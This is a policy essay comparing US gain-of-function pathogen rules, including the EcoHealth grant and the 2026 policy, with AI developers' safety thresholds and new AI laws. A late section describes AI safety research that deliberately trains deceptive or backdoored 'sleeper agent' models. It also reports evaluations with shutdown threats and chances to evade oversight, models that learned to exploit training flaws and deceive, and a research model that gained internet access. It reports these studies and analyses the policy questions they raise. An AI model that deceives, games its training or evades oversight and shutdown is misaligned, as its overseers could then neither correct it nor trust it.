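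This default makes a vague threshold much less dangerous, but it works better for safeguards than for bans. Filters and tighter security cost money and annoy some users, but a company can relax them if later tests are reassuring. If the consequence were a permanent ban on the model, the developer would have a strong incentive to conclude that it could rule out the danger. A red line for AI therefore needs more precise wording than a trigger for extra safeguards. The 2026 pathogen policy mistakenly does the opposite, defining the trigger for review but not the trigger for the ban.

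The default also depends on who applies it. Anthropic judged its own model in 2025, and a company under more commercial pressure could declare the danger ruled out on similar results. Outsiders would at least have evidence to dispute that judgment, because the leading developers publish reports on their models' test results. There is no comparable public record of the P3CO reviewers' decisions.

AI thresholds are also clearer than the pathogen rules in that several developers name the baseline for measuring uplift. If P3CO had specified a baseline for hybrids, the university and its critics would have had less to argue about.

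The "poor template" argument is about half right on wording. HHS left its central phrase, "reasonably anticipated", undefined for years, and anyone who copies the phrase alone will have the same problem. But AI developers wrote equally vague thresholds, mostly without borrowing the wording from biology. They would have written better ones if they had studied what went wrong with the HHS phrase.

### Precise substitutes that stop tracking the danger

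One response is to replace the adjectives with something people can count or look up. The Institute for Progress' *Mitigating risks from dual use research* supported the proposed definition of "reasonably anticipated" but recommended a questionnaire to help researchers apply it. It also suggested minimum values of R0 for commonly studied respiratory pathogens. R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. A minimum R0 would settle what "highly transmissible" means, but reviewers would still have to guess the R0 of a virus that nobody has made.

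The DURC list of 15 agents was the most precise trigger the US government had, but it omitted the SARS virus from the start, and new viruses kept appearing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) cites the objection that a list-based approach "assumes that we already know what to worry about". The objection was about the select agent list, which controls who may hold certain pathogens, but it also applies to the DURC list.

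HHS officials told GAO that adding a new pathogen such as the COVID-19 virus to the select agent list would impede the response to an emergency, because clinics and laboratories treating patients would face extra reporting and inspections. The law lets HHS waive those requirements for at most 60 days. Attaching heavy requirements to a precise list can therefore give officials a reason to leave a known danger off it.

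A list also invites evasion, or at least lets people avoid it by accident. Inglesby and colleagues called taxonomic names "imprecise and misleading", especially now that scientists can extensively engineer organisms. They argued that the risk to the public depends on what an experiment produces, not on the name of the starting organism. A laboratory could start with an unlisted organism and produce something more dangerous than anything on the list.

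For AI, the nearest equivalent is the compute threshold. President Biden's order set one at 10²⁶ training operations, which was easy to apply, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. A model well below the threshold can eventually do what only models above it could do when officials chose the number. Developers can also add computing after training, by letting a model work longer on each problem, and a count of training operations doesn't include this. Both can happen without anyone trying to evade the rule, although a company that wanted to avoid a reporting duty could stop training just short of the threshold.

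Test scores track ability more directly than computing power does, but they too become less useful as models improve. Once a model beats the experts on a set of biology questions, evaluators can still score it precisely, but they learn very little from a higher score about whether it could help someone make a weapon. A developer can also train a model to do well or badly on a known test without changing its dangerous abilities very much.

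Thresholds still need to be clear, even though precise proxies have failed. That failure suggests using a proxy to decide which cases deserve a closer look, and leaving the final decision to people who judge the outcome. Inglesby and colleagues proposed a similar approach for pathogens. They would have kept lists as examples to help researchers understand the policy, but the policy would have covered any experiment that could make a pathogen more transmissible, whatever organism it started with.

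They also wanted the government to review its guidance at least every two years, so that the examples kept up with the science. The U.S. government chose to review its 2026 policy at least every four years. That would be a very long time between reviews of an AI test, and developers already revise their frameworks more often. Frequent revision helps when models have outgrown a threshold, but a company approaching its own threshold can just as easily use a revision to avoid crossing it.

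## The charge that the rules were weakly enforced

Even with clearer definitions, someone would still have had to check what researchers were doing. Critics of the P3CO Framework say that risky work could avoid outside review at several points, and that after approving a grant, officials might not notice for years that one of its conditions had been broken. The record supports most of these criticisms. But the special review did change the few projects that reached it, and the worst lapse occurred in ordinary grant monitoring.

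### How a proposal could avoid review

P3CO covered only applications for HHS funding, so privately funded work never had to undergo its review. The DURC policies also covered privately funded work on the 15 listed agents, but only at institutions that took federal life-sciences money. Only the Federal Select Agent Program covered wholly private laboratories, and only if they held a pathogen or toxin on its list.

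White House officials told GAO that they had aimed the rules at federally funded research because they understood that federal money paid for most of this work. The privately funded share, which the rules left out, may have been small, but the officials couldn't tell the auditors how large it was. GAO had recommended in 2009 that a single federal body regularly evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories, which would have helped to measure that share. The White House disagreed, and nobody had carried out the recommendation by December 2025.

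An NIH applicant faced more scrutiny, though it began with the applicant's own description of the work. At NIH's infectious disease institute, a programme officer looked for proposals that might qualify, and a committee decided which to refer to the department. White House guidance had suggested giving this job to an office that did not report to the head of the body proposing to fund the research. The committee instead belonged to the institute that would fund the work, and a referral would delay a project the institute already favoured.

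GAO was more lenient about this than many critics. It compared P3CO with five elements of effective oversight and found shortcomings in two, the ability to perform reviews and transparency. It did not list independence as one of them. It had trouble judging technical expertise because HHS would not disclose who sat on the departmental review group.

To explain the secrecy, HHS officials told the auditors that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that publishing details of unfunded proposals could expose researchers' intellectual property. HHS could still have described the reviewers' qualifications without naming them, and explained how they applied the eight criteria. NIH already publishes how it selects its ordinary peer reviewers and what expertise they need.

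The funding agency could ignore the advice from a departmental review, because the National Security Council had decided that only the funder could make an award or set its conditions. There is no sign that NIH used this freedom to weaken a safeguard. By 2022, NIH had funded two projects after review, and GAO found that the grant conditions for both matched the recommendations.

### Four projects

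The department reviewed four projects while P3CO was active, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*. Two were influenza projects that had passed peer review in 2013. NIH redirected their money to other work during the funding pause and let them continue in 2018, after the departmental review. The researchers on a third project switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. GAO reports that by July 2025 researchers had made three of the four projects acceptable by modifying them or removing parts, and the fourth had received no funding.

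The department did scrutinize the projects it received, but it received only four, which raises doubts about the earlier screening. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year involving the DURC agents. Most of those would not have made a pathogen more dangerous, so the figure does not measure missed referrals. Some researchers may also have dropped the riskiest part of a proposal before referral, which the institute's committee offered as an alternative to departmental review. The low number of referrals could therefore mean that the earlier screening worked well or that it missed many projects that should have been referred.

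GAO's 2026 audit was largely about the public's inability to tell how well the rules were enforced. It found that HHS agencies' procedures for assessing risks and safeguards were consistent with standard biosafety guidance. But the agencies did not regularly publish the outcomes of their reviews, the safeguards they had required or the number of higher-risk projects they supported. They had much of this information, and in December 2024 they sent the White House a report on the risks and safeguards of their DURC projects, but they did not give the public an equivalent.

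Food and Drug Administration officials told the auditors that they did not publish such information because no rule required it. They also said the agency had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks. Officials at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supported releasing general information, such as the number of projects refused over risk. The Select Agent Program already publishes how many restricted experiments it approves and denies each year, so security is unlikely to be the reason for withholding totals. HHS took no position on GAO's recommendation to share more, but promised transparency once the replacement policy was in place.

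### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

In May 2014, NIH's infectious disease institute awarded EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit that studied diseases emerging from wildlife, a five-year grant to research bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The grant never went to departmental review. It usually comes up in arguments about the origin of COVID-19, but the oversight failures are the same whatever the origin was.

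In May 2016, institute staff read EcoHealth's latest progress report and suspected that the work fell under the funding pause. They gave EcoHealth 15 days to determine whether it did. EcoHealth replied that its hybrid viruses were highly unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and report if any grew much better than expected. The institute agreed that the pause did not apply and wrote a version of this offer into the grant. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), the limit was ten times the parent strain's growth, or one "log". If a hybrid exceeded it, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with that virus and send the institute the data.

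This was a better rule than most in P3CO because it specified a number, a baseline and an action. The institute then accidentally left it out of the 2017 renewal. When staff restored it in 2018, they changed the baseline to "wild type strains" and told EcoHealth to notify them immediately, but no longer explicitly told it to stop. They also decided that P3CO did not apply. NIH officials explained to GAO that nobody had shown these bat viruses could infect humans, and that they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in people.

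EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due at the end of September 2019 and arrived on August 3, 2021. NIH's rules required staff to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found no evidence that anyone had asked for the report before July 2021. When NIH staff read the report, they concluded that one experiment had apparently exceeded the growth limit and that EcoHealth should have told them at once.

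EcoHealth replied that it had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, in April 2018. NIH staff thought the two reports probably described different experiments, and in any case did not accept an annual report as immediate notice. The inspector general, whose auditors did not assess the science, agreed with NIH about the notice but found that NIH had never clearly explained how, or how quickly, a grantee should give it.

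If EcoHealth was right about the experiment, NIH had the result for more than three years without reacting. The grant terms for the fourth year also omitted the limit, although HHS maintains that it still applied.

NIH asked EcoHealth for the original laboratory notebooks, which might have settled the argument, in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth didn't have them. It forwarded the requests to the Wuhan institute and received no answer. Federal rules required EcoHealth's agreement with the institute to include a clause giving EcoHealth access to the institute's records, but the agreement had no such clause. Staff from the two organizations had met at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, but EcoHealth had relied on the institute's cooperation, which stopped after the pandemic began.

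EcoHealth also blamed the late report on being locked out of NIH's online system. NIH's records showed no lockout, and showed that EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days in the two years before it submitted the report.

NIH's first attempt to punish EcoHealth failed. In April 2020 it terminated the grant "for convenience", a reason the inspector general found invalid under federal rules. NIH reinstated the grant that July but suspended it at the same time. It ended the Wuhan institute's share in August 2022 and, according to Chemistry World, reinstated the rest in May 2023.

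HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023 and suspended EcoHealth on May 15, 2024. HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) made EcoHealth ineligible until May 14, 2029. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak After COVID Select Reveals* (2025) reported that HHS had also debarred EcoHealth's former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. Both Republicans and Democrats on the House subcommittee that investigated the pandemic had criticised EcoHealth's conduct as a grantee.

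The government could therefore impose a severe penalty, but it took more than four and a half years after the missed deadline to impose it. It also used a general power to exclude irresponsible grantees, which would have existed without any rules on gain-of-function research. The lesson for AI is that a precise threshold doesn't enforce itself. EcoHealth's growth limit was about as precise as such a rule can be, but it still depended on the grantee reporting a bad result and an official noticing when the report didn't come.

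### What the 2026 policy adds

Congress responded to some of these problems before HHS suspended EcoHealth. A federal statute (reproduced by CustomsMobile) requires regular monitoring of covered research throughout a project, including work by partners paid through the main grantee. If research not covered by the policy unexpectedly produces results involving an enhanced pathogen, officials must identify and review that research.

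The July 2026 policy also backs researchers' written attestations with penalties, and institutions certify applications under penalty of law. Each year the independent review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations, which classify a project as neither DGOF nor potential DGOF. Violators can lose their current federal funding and their eligibility for up to five years, and the government may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's.

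A less conspicuous provision, which may matter more, requires recipients to confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery. A technician who knew that a professor's attestation was false would therefore have a financial reason to come forward, even if no one audited the project.

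The 25% is a maximum, and the U.S. government set no minimum. If the body audited 25% of attestations at random, a researcher who signed one false attestation would have a one-in-four chance of an audit, and a researcher who signed four would have a 68% chance of at least one being audited. If the body audited only 5%, the chance for the researcher who signed four would fall to about 19%. The auditors would still have to recognise that an attestation was false.

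The new body is less secretive than the old review group. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. But it is only partly independent of the funders, because the funding agencies set it up and the agency considering a project still makes the final decision.

The policy would almost certainly have prevented EcoHealth's work in Wuhan, because it prohibits funding for life-sciences research in countries of concern. If the result might have been DGOF, the policy would also have required a report within 24 hours instead of "immediately". But it could not have made NIH staff ask for a missing report. Auditing attestations would not necessarily have helped either, because audits check how researchers classify their work beforehand, and EcoHealth had told NIH that a dangerous result was highly unlikely.

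None of these audits or penalties has been publicly tested. Until the review body starts work, nobody knows how many attestations it will audit or what evidence its auditors will demand. It is also unclear whether agencies will impose the full five years for an honest mistake, or how a court would decide whether someone had lied about an undefined "substantial risk". Privately funded work will also remain hard to see, because agencies may treat institutions' annual reports on it as confidential business information.

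### Enforcing AI developers' promises

AI developers combine roles that P3CO divided between a scientist, a funder and a department. A company usually builds the model, chooses most of the tests, decides whether the results cross its threshold and approves the release. Government institutes and private evaluators test some models before release, mostly by agreement with the developer. The US government also intervened in some releases in 2026, but not to enforce the companies' own frameworks.

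Three laws now attach penalties to part of this system: California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The two state laws cover the largest developers. The EU Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category.

| Law | Main duties | In effect | Maximum penalty |
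|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
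| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect models against theft and attack | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million. California's law applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. EcoHealth had much more to fear from its regulator because it depended heavily on federal grants.

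California's law makes a company's own promises enforceable, because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its published framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer that expects to miss a commitment can lawfully withdraw it first.

Developers had loosened or missed commitments before any of these penalties existed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no safety documentation for it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the openness commitments it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework by about three months.

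Anthropic changed its rules openly. In May 2025, about a week before activating its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. In February 2026, Version 3.0 of its policy dropped an earlier promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. That may be right, but the company could have foreseen this just as easily when it made the promise.

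A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, is closer to the cases that California will have to decide. OpenAI treated the model as having reached its High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing the model without the protections its framework required against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Boston University had similarly defended its hybrid virus by arguing that the rule did not cover its work.

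In California, at least, the company does not make the final decision, because the attorney general can take such a dispute to court. But developers now have a reason to write frameworks that are hard to break. Promising to apply "appropriate" safeguards carries much less legal risk for a company than promising to stop at a stated test result, but it is also much less useful to everyone else.

### What weak rules built

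Applying weak rules can still prepare staff to apply stronger ones. The NIH staff who questioned EcoHealth's work in 2016 knew what to look for because the funding pause had made such checks part of their job. In April 2020, institute staff noticed a possible enhanced pathogen in another EcoHealth application and asked for details. They decided the application did not need departmental review, but added a condition to the June award requiring EcoHealth to stop work and notify them if certain results appeared.

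The rules may also have encouraged researchers to volunteer information. In April 2021, an official at a research institution voluntarily told the CDC about planned work that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. That warning led the CDC to add hybrids of the COVID-19 and SARS viruses to the select agent list in November, which brought any laboratory that made one, whether public or private, under federal control.

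The committees that universities set up under the 2014 DURC policy can also do the reviews that the 2026 policy requires. The government would have found it much harder to demand signed risk assessments from institutions that had never done one.

This is a good argument for starting with weak rules, but it doesn't justify keeping them weak. Knowledgeable officials oversaw EcoHealth's grant, which had a clear limit, yet for almost two years nobody at NIH asked for the report that would have shown whether the work had stayed within it. Norms also have little effect on researchers who would rather not know whether a rule applies.

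Voluntary AI frameworks have followed a similar course, but faster. Less than two and a half years after the first one appeared, California required the largest developers to publish and follow one, regardless of who funded their work. Fourteen years after the first DURC policy, the federal rules on gain-of-function research still don't apply to a private laboratory that takes no federal money, unless it works with something on the select agent list.

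## The opposite complaint, that broad rules stop useful research

Many scientists who work under the pathogen rules think the rules stop too much research. Their best argument is that the outcomes on the list are also what doctors most need to understand, because drug resistance, immune evasion, transmissibility and host range are what make a pathogen dangerous. A rule broad enough to catch every dangerous experiment on them will also catch a lot of ordinary medical research. Patients are harmed, usually without knowing it, because nobody can identify the drug that a cancelled study would have led to. The penalties also encourage too much caution, since the government can punish a researcher who fails to identify a dangerous project, but nobody is penalized for refusing to fund a useful one.

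Virologists say the benefit of the most controversial experiments is better surveillance. *What the heck is 'gain-of-function'?* (Czopek, 2026) quotes Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, defending the H5N1 studies on this ground. H5N1 has since spread to American dairy cattle. By December 2025 the CDC had confirmed 41 human cases linked to dairy herds, according to GAO, and researchers were checking the virus for changes that might help it spread between people. Marc Lipsitch doubts that laboratory results help much with identifying such changes, because evolution is partly random and a mutation that matters in one strain may not matter in another.

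### The MERS mice

The 2014 funding pause stopped work on a mouse model of MERS only because its wording covered harm to any mammal. At an expert meeting that December, the researchers argued that their changes would probably make the virus worse only for mice. This convinced Tom Inglesby, who had criticised the bird flu experiments. He told NPR that it seemed "reasonable and prudent" to end the moratorium on coronavirus work (KPBS, 2014).

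NIH told some of the researchers the next day that they could continue. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reported that NIH released seven studies from the pause after about two months, five on mouse models of MERS and two on influenza. The delay was short but unwelcome, since people were catching MERS at the time. NIH could correct the mistake quickly because the pause allowed exemptions and because even a leading critic of risky research agreed that this work should go ahead.

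It is harder to tell whether the pause drove scientists away. The Congressional Research Service said it might delay results, push researchers out of the field for lack of money, and move work to countries with fewer restrictions, but called the actual impact unclear. Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland, one of the scientists whose MERS work NIH had released from the pause, still spoke of "much uncertainty" among researchers when it ended in 2017, according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse*. Such uncertainty could easily deter students from entering the field, but there is no record of those who chose another subject because of it.

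### The projects suspended in 2025

The 2025 suspensions are much stronger evidence of overreach. NIH searched its grants for work that met the definition in President Trump's executive order and suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. NIH had flagged twelve of these under the outcome about resistance to treatment. The group says most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to identify genes that let the bacteria resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. In others, researchers were trying to weaken the bacteria.

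The group has an obvious interest in tuberculosis funding, but *Science* also reported that about half of the suspended projects concerned the disease. According to the same report, which appears in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), some of the others studied the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses and involved no direct work with a pathogen. Those projects do not seem to have met the order's definition, which required work on an infectious agent or toxin.

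Officials had a better case for looking at tuberculosis, because an experiment might make the bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Scientists don't usually consider tuberculosis a likely source of a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, but resistance would weaken the second reason. Treatment Action Group, however, maintains that the studies were examining resistance that already exists in nature, and NIH experts seem to have agreed in many cases. The group cites a *Washington Post* report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's deputy director, overrode agency reviewers and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the reviewers had considered safe.

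If that report is right, the broad definition was only part of the problem, but a narrower one would have given Memoli less room to overrule the reviewers. Tuberculosis was not on the 2012 list of 15 agents, so nobody could have used the first DURC policy to stop these studies.

In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations (ASM, 2025). It said the stop-work orders covered experiments that tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years, and warned that the suspensions would drive scientists out of some fields. It also said the suspensions were halting the development of new tuberculosis drugs and diagnostics, but that is probably too strong. Treatment Action Group describes the suspended projects as mostly basic science, meant to find new targets for drugs and vaccines, so the loss is a delay of unknown length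 to treatments the research might have led to.

Forty projects were still suspended a year later, already a much longer delay than the MERS studies faced. Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension, but *Science* reported only that NIH had since stopped at least several more, so the worst fears of 2025 do not seem to have come true.

### The reaction to the 2026 policy

The society repeated its complaint the day after the administration published the new policy. ASM (2026) said it supported robust oversight, but objected that the policy treated some research as "dangerous" even though it had followed all existing safety guidance. It predicted that a ban on "swaths of research" would leave the country less prepared for infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe,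 rather than prohibit it.

Gigi Gronvall went further, telling *Science*, in a passage excerpted by SEJ, that she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also accused the administration of treating scientists, rather than disease, as the enemy and betting that no serious outbreak would happen during its term. Nobody outside the administration can know what it intended, and the policy's text gives no sign of such a plan, but a policy can deter researchers even if that isn't its purpose. Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter rules for years, shared her worry that uncertainty over the wording would hold back very low-risk research.

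The critics are less convincing when they say the old safeguards were good enough. Felicia Goodrum, a microbiologist at Dartmouth, told Czopek that institutions and funders already review experiments carefully, and that guardrails exist against high-risk work with little benefit. These safeguards existed in writing, but NIH went almost two years without asking EcoHealth Alliance for an overdue report.

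### How much the research has achieved

The harm from overbroad rules depends on what the research would have produced, and experts disagree about that. GAO reviewed the record of experiments that could make a microorganism more dangerous to people, and interviewed eight specialists. Seven said this research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one called the advances incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped lead to vaccines and treatments.

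One who thought it had helped said researchers had used it to produce the COVID-19 virus quickly in cell culture and test whether a vaccine worked. One who disagreed said that drug developers respond to threats that appear in nature, and that nobody knows whether a dangerous mutation found in a laboratory will ever occur outside one. A 2023 article in the journal *mBio*, which GAO summarises, argued that the bird flu and bat coronavirus experiments had not led directly to any approved vaccine or drug.

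"Directly" is a demanding test for basic research, because a finding may take decades to become useful and may then be only one of many that contribute to a drug. Even the U.S. Government acknowledged, when it announced the 2014 pause, that gain-of-function studies help develop medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and other products used against an outbreak or attack). The sceptics' doubts are mostly about experiments on viruses that might cause a pandemic, so someone could accept all of them and still think it a mistake to suspend 22 tuberculosis projects.

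### The government's reply

The administration denies that it is stopping useful work. According to HHS's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research*, the policy preserves the development of vaccines, treatments, diagnostics and other countermeasures under strong safeguards. In the same document, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research greatly benefits society, and that the new framework reserves the closest scrutiny for work that could create extraordinary risks.

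The policy partly supports this. The U.S. government states in the opening section that the policy "does not prohibit development of essential medical products and medical countermeasures" against bioterrorism and biological weapons. Reviewers could also use the policy's footnote on the benefits of countermeasures to decide that a valuable experiment falls outside the definition of dangerous research, and officials can ask for a faster review of some projects.

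These allowances are most useful late in the process, when researchers have a product to develop or an outbreak to respond to. A study of how tuberculosis bacteria survive treatment comes much earlier, when researchers can only say that somebody may one day use the findings to make a drug. The footnote doesn't explain how much weight that possibility deserves. The faster review has much the same limitation, since preparedness research has to happen before anyone declares an emergency. The route for work critical to national security might cover some of it.

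The tuberculosis and antibody projects were suspended under the 2025 order, not the finished policy, so NIH could still prove the critics wrong by letting the projects resume as soon as its review system is working. If they stay suspended, the government's assurances about useful research will be hard to believe.

### The same complaint about biological AI

In *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025), Lu and Lewis object to discussing biological AI mainly as a "dual-use" technology. They think the label leads policymakers to ask how to reduce the worst risks while giving up as few benefits as possible, when governments should also work to obtain those benefits. As an example of this framing, they cite the 2024 *Science* article by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, which proposed mandatory evaluations.

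They want public money for AI research that companies have little reason to pay for, such as finding new antibiotics or treating extremely rare diseases. They also want governments to track where biological AI is being used and look for benefits that could come sooner. No one has that job under the pathogen rules, and the new review body isn't required to count projects that researchers dropped or never proposed.

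Lu and Lewis object to a narrow agenda, but they don't reject safety testing. They suggest that governments build standard tests, partly to spare developers the expense, and then require developers to use them. Bloomfield and colleagues could accept most of this, since they also favoured openness by default. But a larger research budget doesn't settle what to do with a model that could both find antibiotics and help design a dangerous virus. Lu and Lewis leave such "hard choices" to public deliberation as the evidence improves.

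### Making harmful AI models on purpose

AI safety researchers face a problem similar to the virologists' because they have to try to make a model do dangerous things to find out whether it is dangerous. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes tests in which researchers give a model a goal and access to tools, then introduce a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight, and watch what it does. Some researchers go further and train a model to have a harmful trait so they can study it.

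AI safety researchers call models they deliberately train to misbehave "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) explains that researchers use them to study how misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, arises and whether it can be removed. For *Sleeper Agents*, one of the papers discussed there, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared. They found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and this would have been hard to discover without first making such a model.

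Some AI safety writers use the term "AI gain-of-function research" for work in which researchers deliberately create the thing they fear to defend against it. Not all of these writers want to stop the work. One common worry is that without it, nobody could check whether a proposed safeguard works before relying on it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which made the case for the approach, said there was almost no strong evidence about the most worrying failures, such as a model deceiving the people training it.

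The comparison is fairly good on the reasons for the research and on the main doubt about its value. A model that researchers have trained to deceive may not resemble one that learns deception on its own, just as a virus changed in a laboratory may not resemble the one that evolves in birds. The comparison is weaker on the danger, because researchers can often put a harmful trait into a small model that is too weak to do much damage, whereas the ferret experiments required a virus that spread. However, anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them endlessly.

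### A threshold on research or on release

Company thresholds that restrict only release allow researchers to build a deceptive model, study it and delete it, provided they keep it inside the laboratory. A threshold on research that copied the 2026 pathogen ban, which covers any project that "seeks" a listed outcome, would cover this work if deception were a listed outcome, because someone who trains a model to deceive is plainly seeking deception.

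The ban's other condition, that the work could seriously harm society, ought to exempt a small model in a closed test. But the executive order had a similar condition, and NIH still suspended the tuberculosis and antibody projects. Safety researchers would have good reason to want the rule to explicitly exempt models below a stated size or level of ability.

A rule based on intent would also miss developers who produce the same trait by accident. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models learned to exploit flaws in their training environment, and sometimes to deceive, although the training was meant only to improve their abilities. Regulators could cover accidents by borrowing the words "substantial risk" from the pathogen ban, but the rule might then cover much of the ordinary training of advanced models.

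Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to exempt because evaluators need to run them on the most capable models. They may also have to remove a model's safeguards or train it further to see what a malicious user could do with it. A rule against bringing out dangerous abilities would prevent evaluators from finding out whether a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 had this drawback because it stopped testing as well as training.

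That halt also shows why a threshold on release isn't enough, since the model that gained internet access was still a research model. A threshold on research could require isolation and tight security for experiments on models above a certain level of ability, without forbidding the experiments. Such a rule would barely affect a team studying deception in a small model, but a team that wanted to make a frontier model deceptive would first have to show that it could keep the model contained.

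## How much risk the rules accepted

No laboratory can guarantee perfect containment, so any rule that permits dangerous work accepts some chance of disaster. None of the US pathogen rules sets a numerical limit on that chance. The 2012 DURC policy required agencies to mitigate risks "where appropriate". P3CO reviewers had to be satisfied that the potential benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work as well. The phrases "non-trivial likelihood" (2024) and "substantial risk" (2026) describe how likely an experiment is to produce a listed outcome, but neither is given as a percentage. EcoHealth's grant did include a numerical limit, but it applied to how well a virus could grow rather than to expected deaths.

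The P3CO tests resemble an older rule in medical ethics. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, applied the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics for human subjects, to experiments that create such pathogens. On their reading, scientists may risk human life only if the humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risks and there is no safer way to get those benefits. The words "offset" and "justify" both suggest a calculation, which Lipsitch and Inglesby attempted later that year.

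### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) considers work on flu viruses that are deadly and able to spread between people. It uses US records for laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest level of containment.

1. **Infection.** The records showed four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year). Four divided by 2,044 is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
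2. **Spread.** One simulation gave a 10% to 20% chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Using the wider range, 0.2% × 5% is 0.01%, and 0.2% × 60% is 0.12%, which they rounded to 0.1%.
3. **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion. The new virus might kill 1% of those infected, if it were much weaker than H5N1, or 60%, if it were as deadly as H5N1 in known human cases. That gives 16.8 million deaths at the low end and about 1.6 billion at the high end.
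4. **Expected deaths.** Multiplying the low figures gives 0.01% × 16.8 million, or about 1,700 deaths per laboratory-year. The high figures give 0.12% × 1.6 billion, or about 1.9 million.

Lipsitch and Inglesby reported 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths, which is close to what their inputs give. But their range for a pandemic's death toll, 2 million to 1.4 billion, doesn't follow from those inputs. The 2 million is probably a mistake, because their figure of 2,000 expected deaths fits a toll of 16.8 million.

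They also tried a different accident record, from the laboratories of NIH's infectious disease institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. Using this rate raised the expected death toll to between 10,000 and more than 10 million per worker per year.

They meant their figures as an illustration and asked for a fuller assessment by people with no personal stake in the answer. They thought the figures might be too high for laboratories with extra protection and too low for countries with weaker standards.

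### Fouchier's 33 billion years

Six weeks later, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier used the same federal records to calculate that an infection at his laboratory would spread to someone else less than once every 33 billion years. He called the risk "negligible", noting that the planet is about 5 billion years old.

The upper end of Fouchier's estimate is about 40 million times lower than the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table breaks down that gap and includes the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby raised in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

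| Fouchier's change | Risk falls by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses. The records had none, so he used "fewer than one" instead of four. | 4 | Laboratories in several other countries had had accidental viral infections. |
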